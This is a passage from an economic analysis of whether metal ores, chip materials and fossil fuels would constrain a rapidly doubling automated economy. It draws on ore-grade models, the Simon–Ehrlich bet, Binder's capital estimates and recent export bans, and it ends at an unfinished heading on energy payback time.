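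Even the less optimistic series supports Forethought's account of the past. A constant real price would mean that better mining methods made up for poorer deposits and kept pace with progress in the rest of the economy. A 41% rise since 1900 means that extraction fell only slightly behind. The world economy grew roughly fortyfold in that time, a little over five doublings, so real prices rose by about 7% per doubling. If raw materials make up 5% of all costs, this added about a third of a percent to total costs with each doubling. That corresponds to a ν of about 0.005, far below even the lower of the two earlier estimates of the learning exponent φ, which was 1/6.

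This figure is probably too low for an automated economy. Machinery has become cheaper relative to consumer goods and services, so the price of materials has risen more relative to machines. Jacks also notes that official figures may overstate US inflation, which would mean real commodity prices rose more than measured. Cartels and price controls have also affected prices. Still, the drag would have to be many times larger than in the past century to cancel the gains from learning.

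### A model in which technology keeps up with demand

Schwerhoff and Stuermer try to explain why the prices of non-renewable resources stayed flat while extraction soared. The world extracted about 3.3 million tons of these resources in 1700 and 21 billion tons in 2018. Extraction doubled more than twelve times over that period, while the world economy doubled between seven and eight times.

Their explanation is that poorer deposits usually contain far more material in total than rich ones. Let O be the lowest ore grade that miners can work, meaning the share of useful metal in the rock. In the model, the total quantity they can reach is

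S = −δ ln O,

where δ measures how abundant the metal is. Every time the grade halves, the same additional quantity comes within reach. Research lowers the workable grade by the same percentage for each unit of effort, so another ton of reserves always needs the same amount of research. The price therefore stays constant however much metal people want.

The equation implies that ore grades fall sharply when extraction grows exponentially. If miners have worked everything down to a grade of 1%, doubling the total they have ever extracted would take them down to 0.01%, because ln 0.0001 is twice ln 0.01. They would then have to dig a hundred times as much rock for each ton of metal. In the model, a ton of metal would still cost the same, because every grade has the same extraction cost once researchers have invented the right machine for it. The constant price follows from that assumption as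 much as from geology.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that prices would rise if technology improved too slowly to offset falling ore grades. They also mention a possible barrier for some metals at very low concentrations, where the atoms are trapped inside other minerals. They present evidence that copper grades have fallen more slowly in recent times, which they take as a sign of diminishing returns to research.

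In their model, inventors also respond immediately. Within a single period, miners see the demand, inventors design new machines, and the miners use them to extract the metal. This simplification is reasonable for a study of three centuries, but it leaves out the delays that would matter most in a fast-growing economy. Fast growth also matters for their remark that the crust holds so much metal that supplies are "close enough to infinity for all practical economic purposes". By their figures, it contains about 75 million times as much copper as the world mines in a year, which would last only about 26 years if output doubled annually. That still allows enormous growth, so the constraint would be how quickly and cheaply miners could reach the copper.

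### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of resource scarcity was a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and expensive. Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, searching for new supplies, recycling and inventing substitutes, which would bring prices down again.

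Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in the autumn of 1980 the two sides bet on $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around a fifth, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

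Accounts differ on how far the basket's price fell. Our World in Data takes the cheque to mean that $1,000 of metals had lost $576 in value. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* gives a real fall of 36%, which fits the individual prices better. The cheque was probably in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen about 58% since 1980, so the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580, and 36% of that is roughly $570.

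Others later checked what would have happened in other years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, used every possible starting year from 1900, and Human Progress compared the metals' prices with manual workers' wages instead of consumer prices.

| Study | Version of the bet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | All 10-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
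| Kiel and colleagues | All 25-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal in each decade since 1900 | About even |
| Human Progress | 10-year periods up to 2019, compared with wages | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Human Progress | The same, leaving out years when the US was at war | Simon wins 69.9% |

Kiel and colleagues found that 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst of the 99 ten-year periods for Ehrlich. Their percentages are less precise than they look, because most of these periods overlap and a century contains only about ten separate decades. The comparison with wages shows that workers can buy more metal with an hour's pay, but wages would no longer measure the cost of production in an economy where robots do the work.

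Events unrelated to scarcity also influenced the bet's outcome. Tin became cheaper after an international cartel collapsed in 1985. Copper fits Simon's argument better, because miners had worked out a new extraction method, as the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* points out. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, an investment that pays off when prices fall, and questions whether Simon's profit is good evidence that innovation overcomes scarcity. Ehrlich later declined Simon's proposal for a second bet, and Simon rejected Ehrlich's counteroffer.

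Long-run data are more informative than any version of the bet. Our World in Data sides with Simon on balance, because prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900 even though production has grown enormously. Kirchner agrees, but adds that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900, among the metals in the bet for which Jacks has data.

### Four ways out of scarcity

Around 1900, smelters needed fairly rich copper ore because they had no cheap way to separate fine grains of copper mineral from waste rock. Froth flotation, which Australian mills were using on zinc ore by about 1905, provided one. The mill grinds the ore to powder, mixes it with water and a little oil, and blows air through the mixture. The oil coats the metal-bearing grains, which stick to the bubbles and float to the top, while the waste sinks. Flotation and large open pits made it profitable to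 mine ore with only 1–2% copper. The average ore mined today is less than 1% copper, compared with about 20% for the ore miners worked 5,000 years ago.

In the mid-nineteenth century, aluminium was a new material and a luxury. It is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but nobody could separate it cheaply from oxygen. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to do this by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten salt and splitting it with an electric current. Within about a decade, the price fell from several dollars a pound to less than one. Most overhead power lines now use aluminium instead of copper, which reduces the need for copper ore but increases the need for electricity, because smelting a ton of aluminium takes around 14 megawatt-hours.

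Nitrogen fertiliser shows how an industry can stop depending on a mineral deposit. In 1898, the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat harvests would fall short once Chile's nitrate deposits ran out. Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909 that ammonia could be made from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process. The first factory opened in Germany in 1913. Roughly half of the world's people now eat food that depends on synthetic nitrogen.

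New drilling methods let US companies extract shale oil that geologists already knew about. US oil production peaked at about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and fell to about 5 million by 2008. Companies then combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure water and sand, and production passed its old peak in 2018. Stuermer and Schwerhoff, in *Technological Change in Resource Extraction and Endogenous Growth*, describe technological change as central to the shale boom.

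All four cases support Forethought, but each took decades. The dates in the table are approximate.

| Innovation | First success | Large effect on the market | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flotation | 1905, on zinc ore | 1920s, for copper | 20 |
| Electrolytic aluminium | 1886 | 1950s, when output passed copper's | 70 |
| Synthetic nitrogen | 1909 | 1930, after it had displaced most Chilean nitrate | 20 |
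| Shale | 1981, first trials in Texas | 2010 | 30 |

Low prices, patent disputes and cautious investors delayed these technologies, as did the time needed for research. An economy under more pressure might have moved faster.

### When relief came late or not at all

Sometimes innovation made scarcity worse. Larger ships with better equipment caught so many cod off Newfoundland that the stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting tens of thousands of people out of work. The government lifted the ban in 2024 but allowed only a small catch. Consumers found other fish to eat, but the region never got its old industry back.

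Phosphate made Nauru, a small Pacific island, one of the richest countries per person for a time. Mining stripped most of the island before the main deposits ran low around 2000, and incomes collapsed. Farmers elsewhere bought phosphate from other countries. Losses like these barely affect world prices, so prices can stay flat while particular places suffer lasting harm.

Worldwide, high commodity prices have more often eased late than not at all. Jacks identifies 91 completed price cycles, in which a commodity's price stayed well above its long-run trend and then fell back. Most peaked 10 to 20 years after they began, and a full cycle averaged more than 30 years. Jacks links these cycles to periods when industry and cities grew quickly. Mines and other suppliers could not expand fast enough at first. High prices then paid for exploration and new technology, which eventually brought prices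 back down.

China's industrialisation is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when demand speeds up. In Jacks's data, the latest commodity cycle began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point by 2023. Kirchner is impressed that markets coped so well, since the 42-commodity index was lower in 2010 than in 1980 despite the boom. But supply took well over a decade to catch up, even though China's economy was doubling only about every seven years at its fastest, and the world economy much more slowly.

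### Copper's century in five years

World copper output has risen about fortyfold since 1900, or 5.3 doublings, about one every 23 years. Output of some other metals has grown more. According to Human Progress' *Update on the five metals from the Simon Ehrlich bet*, chromium output grew by about 78,000%, or between nine and ten doublings, while tin output went through fewer than two. None of the five has come close to seventeen doublings. Chromium, which has doubled most often, is also the only metal that Our World in Data describes as more expensive in recent decades than in the early twentieth century.

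Copper's real price today is close to its price in 1900, even though the average grade of US copper ore fell over much of that time, from about 2% around 1910 to roughly 0.5%. Miners therefore had to dig and grind about four times as much rock for each ton of copper. If costs are proportional to the amount of rock, the real cost of handling a ton of rock must have fallen by about 75%, or about 1.2% a year.

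If an automated economy repeated this growth in five years and ore grades fell just as far, the effect on the price would depend on whether innovation advances with production or with time.

| What drives innovation in mining | Fall in the cost of handling rock | Copper price after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production | 75% | unchanged |
| Production and time equally | about 50% | 1.9 times as high |
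| Time alone | 6% | 3.8 times as high |

The middle row matches the earlier finding on Second World War military production. None of these outcomes would stop growth by itself. The world's yearly copper production is worth only about 0.2% of GDP, so even a fourfold price rise would cost well under 1% of GDP. Seventeen doublings are a much harder test, because an error that is harmless over five would compound over the next twelve.

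The case for the top row is that mining companies learn by mining. They search harder when prices rise, and a larger industry can pay for more research and try more methods at once. The case for the bottom row is that much of the progress in mining came from outside the industry, through better steel, engines, explosives and computers. As with manufactured goods, the historical record cannot separate the two explanations.

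### Opening new mines

New deposits take even longer to come into use than new methods. S&P Global found that mines opened between 2020 and 2023 had taken about 18 years on average to go from discovery to production. An economy that began doubling every year when a deposit was discovered would complete all seventeen doublings before the mine opened.

However, building the mine usually takes only two or three of those 18 years. The rest is spent drilling to measure the deposit, doing engineering studies, raising money, getting permits or waiting for a better price. Forethought's estimate leaves out regulation, and robots could drill many holes at once. Miners could also begin with deposits that geologists have already mapped, or expand existing mines. Annual doublings would then be possible in principle if the industry built far ahead of demand, as chipmakers would have to.

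The United States replaced a scarce raw material very quickly during the Second World War. After Japan cut off most of the natural rubber supply in 1942, American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1945. Output doubled more than six times in four years, which is faster than Binder expects an automated economy to grow. The government paid for the plants, and rival companies shared their patents.

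But German chemists had developed this kind of rubber years before, and American companies already knew how to make it. The war effort therefore shows how fast an industry can expand production of a known substitute rather than invent a new one. An automated economy could likewise switch to aluminium wiring within a few years, but developing a good motor without copper or rare metals would take longer if nobody had already designed one.

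### Whether AI would shorten the wait

AI could speed up exploration and the search for new materials. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to analyse geological data, raised $537 million in January 2025. Its largest project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, where the ore is several times richer than today's average. If AI found many more such deposits, ore grades would fall more slowly than they did in the past century, and there would be less need for better extraction methods.

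Mingomba also shows which steps AI does not remove. Earlier companies had found the deposit, and KoBold used its methods mainly to understand its shape and decide where to drill. The ore lies deep underground, so miners must sink shafts to reach it. KoBold has been aiming for production in the 2030s, about a decade after it joined the project in 2022.

In January 2025, Microsoft scientists presented MatterGen in *Nature*. The model proposes crystal structures that might have the properties a user specifies. In one test, the researchers asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed compounds and measured 169 gigapascals. The model had narrowed an enormous search to a few candidates, but a useful material must also be cheap to produce, easy to shape and durable. Engineers have typically needed ten to twenty years to take a new material from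 the laboratory to wide use.

These systems are much weaker than the AI that Forethought's argument assumes. If AI took over mining and materials research as quickly as it took over parts of Anthropic's research in 2026, past timetables would be a poor guide. But most of Anthropic's research happens on computers, while mining engineers have to wait for drills, pilot plants and ore samples. Robots could run many physical tests in parallel, which would help when researchers need more attempts, but less when each attempt depends on the result of the last.

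Davidson and Hadshar also point out that the human body, a capable physical worker, is made mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements. They therefore expect energy rather than rare materials to set the final limit on the number of robots. This is a good argument about what is physically possible, but it doesn't show when engineers could replace the metals in motors, power lines and chip factories. They accept that resources could still be a bottleneck along the way.

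Whether that bottleneck would matter depends on how much AI shortened the slowest steps relative to the economy's doubling time. If AI and robots cut the time from discovering a deposit to producing from it from 18 years to three, output could still double three times before a new mine opened if the economy doubled every year, and twelve times if it doubled every three months.

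## How much harder minerals would be to extract in a much larger economy

Copper ore today contains about 0.5% copper, so miners dig up and grind roughly 200 tons of rock for each ton of metal. If the ore contained 0.25%, they would need 400 tons. Smelting costs per ton of copper would hardly change, because mills first remove most of the waste rock and send smelters a powder that is about 30% copper, whatever ore it came from.

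When the ore grade halves, mining and milling cost about twice as much per ton of metal, but the total cost rises by less. If mining and milling make up half the cost of copper, for example, the total rises by half.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites two studies whose results fall on either side of this simple rule. Fizaine and Court compared the energy needed to produce 34 metals, including smelting, and their result implies that halving the ore grade raises energy use by about 50%. Koppelaar and Koppelaar studied only mining and milling, and found that energy use rose faster than the amount of rock, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely to free the metal-bearing grains. Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining rises in exact proportion to the amount of rock.

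Better methods can offset some of the increase. A study by Calvo and colleagues found that ore grades at Chilean copper mines fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013. That drop alone would have meant a third more rock per ton of copper. Total energy use rose by 46% over the same period, but production also rose by about 30%, so energy use per ton of copper rose by only about 12%.

### Skinner's threshold

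In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the cost of some metals would eventually jump instead of rising smoothly. In copper ore, the metal forms separate mineral grains, which mills can free by crushing. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common minerals. Crushing can't release them, so a processing plant would have to break down all the rock chemically. Skinner thought very little copper lay between these two forms. The boundary is probably at a grade of about 0.1%, and crossing it could raise energy use per ton by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

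The same argument applies to nickel, cobalt, zinc, tin, lead, gold, silver and the platinum metals, but not to iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium or manganese, which are so common that their concentrations fall gradually from rich deposits to ordinary rock.

The chemistry behind the hypothesis is well established, but the evidence for a gap between ore and ordinary rock is much weaker. Mining companies drill where they expect to find ore, so they have little reason to measure how much rock contains 0.05% copper. The jump in energy use is only an estimate, because nobody produces copper commercially from ordinary rock. Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model assumes there is no gap, and that each halving of the grade makes the same additional quantity of metal extractable.

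Miners would need new methods even before they reached the threshold. Conventional milling and flotation stop being practical at a grade of about 0.2%.

### Metals in an economy up to ten times larger

Binder estimates how much more capital mines would need per ton of metal if the economy were 2, 5 or 10 times its present size. The estimates leave out better technology, substitutes and seabed deposits.

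| Metal | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Somewhat poorer ore |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Electricity for smelting |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Permits |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Falling ore grade |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Very little rich ore |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | By-product of copper and nickel |
| Rare earths | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Unwanted metals in the same ore |
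| Platinum metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Few large deposits |

Iron and aluminium would cause little trouble. The richest iron ores contain about 65% iron and the poorest about 30%, so switching entirely to the poorest would only about double the amount of rock mined per ton of iron. *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) lists reserves of 29 billion tons of bauxite, the main aluminium ore, compared with 440 million tons mined in 2025. Merrill adds that most large producers have "essentially inexhaustible" amounts of aluminium in clay and other materials, though bauxite is still cheaper to process.

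Copper matters more. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in buildings, cables and machines, so an economy twice as large would need another 800 million. To get it, miners would have to work ore with 0.37% copper. The grade would fall to 0.25% in an economy five times today's size and to 0.15%, close to Skinner's threshold, in one ten times as large.

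The latest official figures support the first of these estimates but not the last. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026) lists reserves of 980 million tons. Resources, which include deposits that miners might work later, are much larger. Identified deposits held 1.5 billion tons in 2015, and undiscovered ones held an estimated 3.5 billion. Binder gives 2.1 billion for identified resources, but that figure includes 600 million tons that miners had already extracted.

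| Size of economy | Extra copper needed | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tons | Present reserves |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tons | All identified deposits and about half of the undiscovered ones |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tons | More than all estimated resources |

For an economy ten times today's size, Binder's figure of 3.3 therefore depends on copper that the official estimate does not include. Binder warns that the extrapolation probably breaks down at about this point. The ore grade measurements behind it cover only about 1.8 billion tons of copper, so even the estimate for an economy five times today's size extrapolates well beyond them. The official assessment covered only the top 1 to 2.5 kilometres of the crust, so there may be more copper deeper down, but deeper mines also cost more.

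An industrial economy would probably need less copper than this, because it would not copy everything that exists today. In the United States, 42% of copper goes into buildings, including plumbing that robots don't need, and only 7% goes into industrial machinery. Binder calls doubling the whole economy a rough proxy.

Even with less copper per factory, mines would have to produce far more. They produced 23 million tons in 2025. Doubling the world's stock of copper in a single year would take 800 million tons, 35 times as much, so annual output would first have to double about five times.

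Nickel ore is unusually low-grade. A study by Priester and colleagues found only 1.7% of nickel resources in the highest-grade tenth, compared with 15–20% for iron, zinc and the platinum metals. In *Nickel*, Stewart (2026) estimates world resources, including some on the seabed, at more than 350 million tons and 2025 output at 3.9 million tons. Indonesia produced two-thirds of that output, mostly from laterites, which are weathered tropical deposits that have to be processed with acid or in furnaces instead of by flotation.

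Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that usually occur together. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, lists reserves of more than 85 million tons, enough for over 200 years of output at the 2025 rate, but some of the individual metals are in short supply. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, makes up only a small part of the ore. To get enough of it, miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. An automated economy could discard the surplus, and the cost of doing so explains the high figures in Binder's table.

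Mines produce only 450–500 tons of platinum metals a year, mostly from three deposits in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Annual output of iridium, the scarcest of those Binder discusses, is 7 or 8 tons. One kind of electrolyser, a machine for making hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's output would supply less than 20 gigawatts. Alkaline electrolysers need no iridium.

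### Substitutes, scrap and the seabed

If copper became expensive enough, most electrical uses could switch to aluminium, which limits how much a copper shortage could cost. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to match a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 30% larger than copper ones, according to Binder. Flanagan also lists optical fibre as a substitute for copper in communications, and plastic as a substitute in pipes.

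Replacing rare-earth magnets reduces performance more. Ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. A factory can use a heavier motor without much trouble, but a robot with heavier motors in its arms has to move the extra weight.

Recycling is important today but would help a fast-growing economy very little. Scrap contributes about 30% of the US copper supply, most of it offcuts from factories, and about 60% of the nickel supply. If production doubled every year and machines lasted ten years, the machines wearing out in a given year would have been built when production was about a thousandth of that year's level. Recycling all of them would supply about 0.1% of the metal needed for new ones. Even if machines lasted only three years, the share would be 12.5%.

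The seabed could supply a great deal of nickel and cobalt. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific, metal-rich lumps called nodules contain about 270 million tons of nickel and 50 million tons of cobalt. Stewart cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tons of nickel in seabed deposits worldwide, and the figure for world resources leaves out most of it. The seabed would add much less to the copper supply, since the zone's nodules contain about 230 million tons of copper, less than a third of what Binder's first doubling would require.

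Vehicles would have to collect the nodules 4 to 6 kilometres below the sea surface and pump them up to a ship. Companies have not yet shown what this costs at commercial scale. Several applied to explore the seabed after a US executive order in April 2025 called for its development.

### Effect on the growth rate

Binder repeated his test of harder extraction for one part of the mining industry at a time. The table shows the growth rate when that part needs 2 to 20 times as much capital. With no increase, the rate is 0.788 per year.

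| Part of the mining industry | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Stone, sand and other non-metallic minerals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |

Binder considers it realistic for the capital needed to extract minerals to increase two to three times for the copper group over the first several doublings, and about 1.5 times for iron and other ores. He estimates that this would lower the growth rate by a total of about 0.02 per year and lengthen the doubling time by about a week. This estimate is cautious, because the table shows that doubling the capital needed in all three groups lowers the rate by only 0.018. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, and the fastest-growing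 economy depends most heavily on steel.

A loss of 0.02 over two or three doublings corresponds to a resource drag of 0.01 to 0.02, far below 1/6, the lower estimate of the learning exponent. Metals alone would therefore not stop growth from accelerating at this stage.

The calculation leaves out some costs. Binder increases only the capital that mines need, although digging and grinding more rock also takes more fuel, electricity and replacement parts. He also doesn't estimate gold and silver separately. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that producing today's quantities of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy's output.

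Gold gives a rough idea of how much it would cost to mine ordinary rock instead of ore. Mines produce about 3,300 tons of gold a year. Ordinary rock contains around 0.003 grams per ton, so producing the same amount from it would require processing about 1.1 trillion tons of rock. If each ton cost $100 to process, the total would be $110 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy.

An industrial economy would need far less gold than that. Electronics uses less than a tenth of the gold that people buy each year, and more than 200,000 tons already exist as jewellery, coins and bars. That would supply electronics for centuries at present rates, or for more than nine years if use in electronics doubled every year. Silver is a harder case because industry uses more than half of it, though copper can replace it in many electrical contacts.

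### Beyond a tenfold increase

The economy would be ten times its present size after only a little over three doublings. The next table shows how long currently estimated resources would last if output doubled every year. The helium figures come from Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*.

| Material | Output in 2025 | Estimated resources | Years at 2025 output | Years if output doubles annually |
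|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 million tons | 5 billion tons | 217 | 7.8 |
| Nickel | 3.9 million tons | 350 million tons | 90 | 6.5 |
| Bauxite | 440 million tons | 55–75 billion tons | 125–170 | 7.0–7.4 |
| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | 40 billion cubic metres | 209 | 7.7 |

Forethought expects chip production to double seventeen times. The economy as a whole might not need to double that many times, but it would probably still grow beyond the range these estimates cover.

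Running out of rich ore would not be disastrous for iron and aluminium, because ordinary rock contains about 5% iron and 8% aluminium, which limits how poor the ore can get. Extracting either metal from common minerals would take more energy and new processing plants, but not the enormous quantities of rock that gold would require.

For copper, the outcome depends on whether Skinner was right. Each increase of 1 in the capital multiplier in Binder's copper row raises 1/λ by about 0.0033, where λ is the economy's annual growth rate. If that pattern continued, an economy whose copper mines needed 100 times as much capital would still grow at about 0.63 per year and double every 13 months. At 1,000 times as much capital, the rate would fall to about 0.22, and doubling would take a little over three years.

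Energy use could be a bigger problem than capital. Chilean producers use very roughly 30 gigajoules per ton of copper. At that rate, producing the world's copper takes about 0.1% of the energy the world now uses. Producing a hundred times as much would take about a tenth of that energy, and producing a thousand times as much would take more than all of it. An automated economy would switch to aluminium long before copper output grew that much.

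### Materials for chips

Chips are made mostly of silicon, the second most common element in the Earth's crust, but making them also requires small amounts of much rarer materials.

| Material | Use | Source | By-product? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers, radio chips, power electronics | Bauxite, some zinc ore | Yes | Silicon or indium phosphide for some uses |
| Germanium | Silicon-germanium layers in chips, optical fibre | Zinc ore, brown coal | Yes | Silicon or gallium arsenide in some electronics |
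| Helium | Cooling wafers, carrying gases, finding leaks | Natural gas | Mostly | Other inert gases for some uses |
| Tungsten | Tiny connections between transistors and wiring | Tungsten ore, about four-fifths of it from China | No | Molybdenum in some layers |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon | Mainly Spruce Pine, North Carolina | No | Synthetic quartz, at a higher price |

Output of a by-product can grow faster than output of the main product only until refiners recover all of it, but they often recover far less. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. The bauxite mined in 2025 therefore held about 22,000 tons, of which refiners recovered only 900. Recovering all of it is unrealistic, but would allow gallium output to double between four and five times without any additional bauxite. Replacing copper with aluminium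 on a large scale would require more bauxite, which would make even more gallium available.

Germanium is harder to assess because few mines or countries report reserves and most producers don't publish their output (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*). The amount of zinc mined would limit much of the germanium supply, and Skinner's threshold would apply to zinc.

Most helium comes from natural gas fields, so its supply depends partly on how long the economy keeps using gas, though some companies are now developing deposits that contain no hydrocarbons. Helium has no substitute for cooling below about −256 °C, but Goodin notes that other inert gases can replace it where a process only needs an unreactive atmosphere. Large users have seldom recycled helium, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. Chip factories release much of their helium chemically unchanged, so they could recover far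 more of it.

Tungsten and high-purity quartz come from their own mines, which can expand without waiting for another industry to grow. Quartz is extremely common, but deposits pure enough for crucibles are rare. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped production at the Spruce Pine quartz mines, but they began to reopen within weeks, and chipmakers had enough stock to carry on.

### Shortages caused by governments and war

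Most recent shortages of chip materials had political causes. China produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to US military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

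AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* reports that gallium prices outside China almost tripled. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. The ore had not become poorer, and China produced about 900 tons of gallium in 2025 although it had the capacity to refine 1,600.

The higher prices were also trivial for the chip industry as a whole. The United States used about 19 tons of gallium in 2025, which would cost roughly $11 million at average import prices. The risk for a chipmaker is that it can't get the material at all, much as it can't get an extra lithography machine by offering more money.

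The war on Iran caused the helium shortage of 2026 by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and production in Qatar. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of world supply and notes that other unreactive gases would cost far more. Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

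Governments then tightened the market or tried to protect their own supplies. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last. In October, the US government classed helium as a critical material because chipmakers need it, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

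Buyers found other suppliers quickly. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Buyers could switch because US plants were already producing helium that they could sell elsewhere. If the shortage had come from a worldwide doubling of demand, buyers would have had to wait for new wells and plants.

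Neon is an even clearer example of scarcity caused by politics. Gas companies extract it from the air, so the world can't run out, but Russia's war in Ukraine still limits supplies of neon, krypton and xenon. Governments can also create scarcity during a glut. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 73% of the world's cobalt, and in February 2025 it banned exports to raise low prices. USGS's *Cobalt* (2026) reports that quotas replaced the ban that October.

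Forethought's 80% estimate leaves out conflict and regulation, so these shortages are not direct evidence against it, but they show how much chipmakers depend on a few suppliers. Robots could reduce that dependence by building refineries elsewhere, since the methods are well known. The United States has not produced new gallium since 1987, but in November 2025 its government awarded $29.9 million for a plant in Louisiana to demonstrate how to recover gallium from industrial waste.

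## Energy, waste heat and the limits of growth on Earth

Robots could recycle copper, but an engine can burn a litre of oil only once. Energy is also harder to do without than any single metal, because every process in a factory needs it.

AI still uses a small share of the world's energy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 for 2030. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

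Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects slower growth from now on, with use tripling by 2030, or doubling about every three years. Grid connections are slow, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in a year. Some US developers plan their own gas power stations, which must be 30–70% larger than average demand would require because AI's power use swings so much. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants and storage as well as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. For comparison, the world uses about 3,300 gigawatts of electricity on average.

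### How far fossil fuels could go

Binder estimates how much fuel it would take to build more copies of the world's physical capital. Roughly a third of all the oil used so far, and a quarter of the gas, went into building the capital that exists today, for example to power steel mills and construction machinery. Most of the rest went into transport and heating.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Used to build today's capital | Still recoverable |
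|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, billion barrels | 1,572 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Natural gas, trillion cubic metres | 150 | 38 | 790 |
| Coal, billion tons | 400 | 130 | more than 10,000 |

A second copy of today's capital would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Vehicles and chemical plants would meanwhile go on using oil, which brings the total to 700–1,000 billion barrels, or about half to two-thirds of what is left. More oil would have to come from oil sands and the Arctic, where producers need $65–90 a barrel to break even, compared with $27 in the Middle East. The remaining oil can therefore support roughly one more copy of today's capital, but an economy five times today's size would need 2,500–3,500 billion barrels, which is more than is left.

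Gas would last longer. Doubling the economy would take about 75 trillion cubic metres and growing it tenfold about 675 trillion, so supplies would become tight at eight to ten times today's size, after only a little over three doublings.

Climate damage would limit the use of coal long before supply did. There is enough coal to build about 77 copies of today's capital stock, if people used it for nothing else. But burning it all would release around 20 trillion tons of carbon dioxide, about eight times as much as people have released since 1850. Even using coal to build an economy ten times today's size would roughly double humanity's cumulative emissions.

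If the economy doubled every year, it would therefore have to replace oil within a year or two and gas soon afterwards. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited for this. Nuclear plants could supply enough energy but take a long time to build, and fusion is still speculative, so solar power is the remaining option.

### Energy payback time

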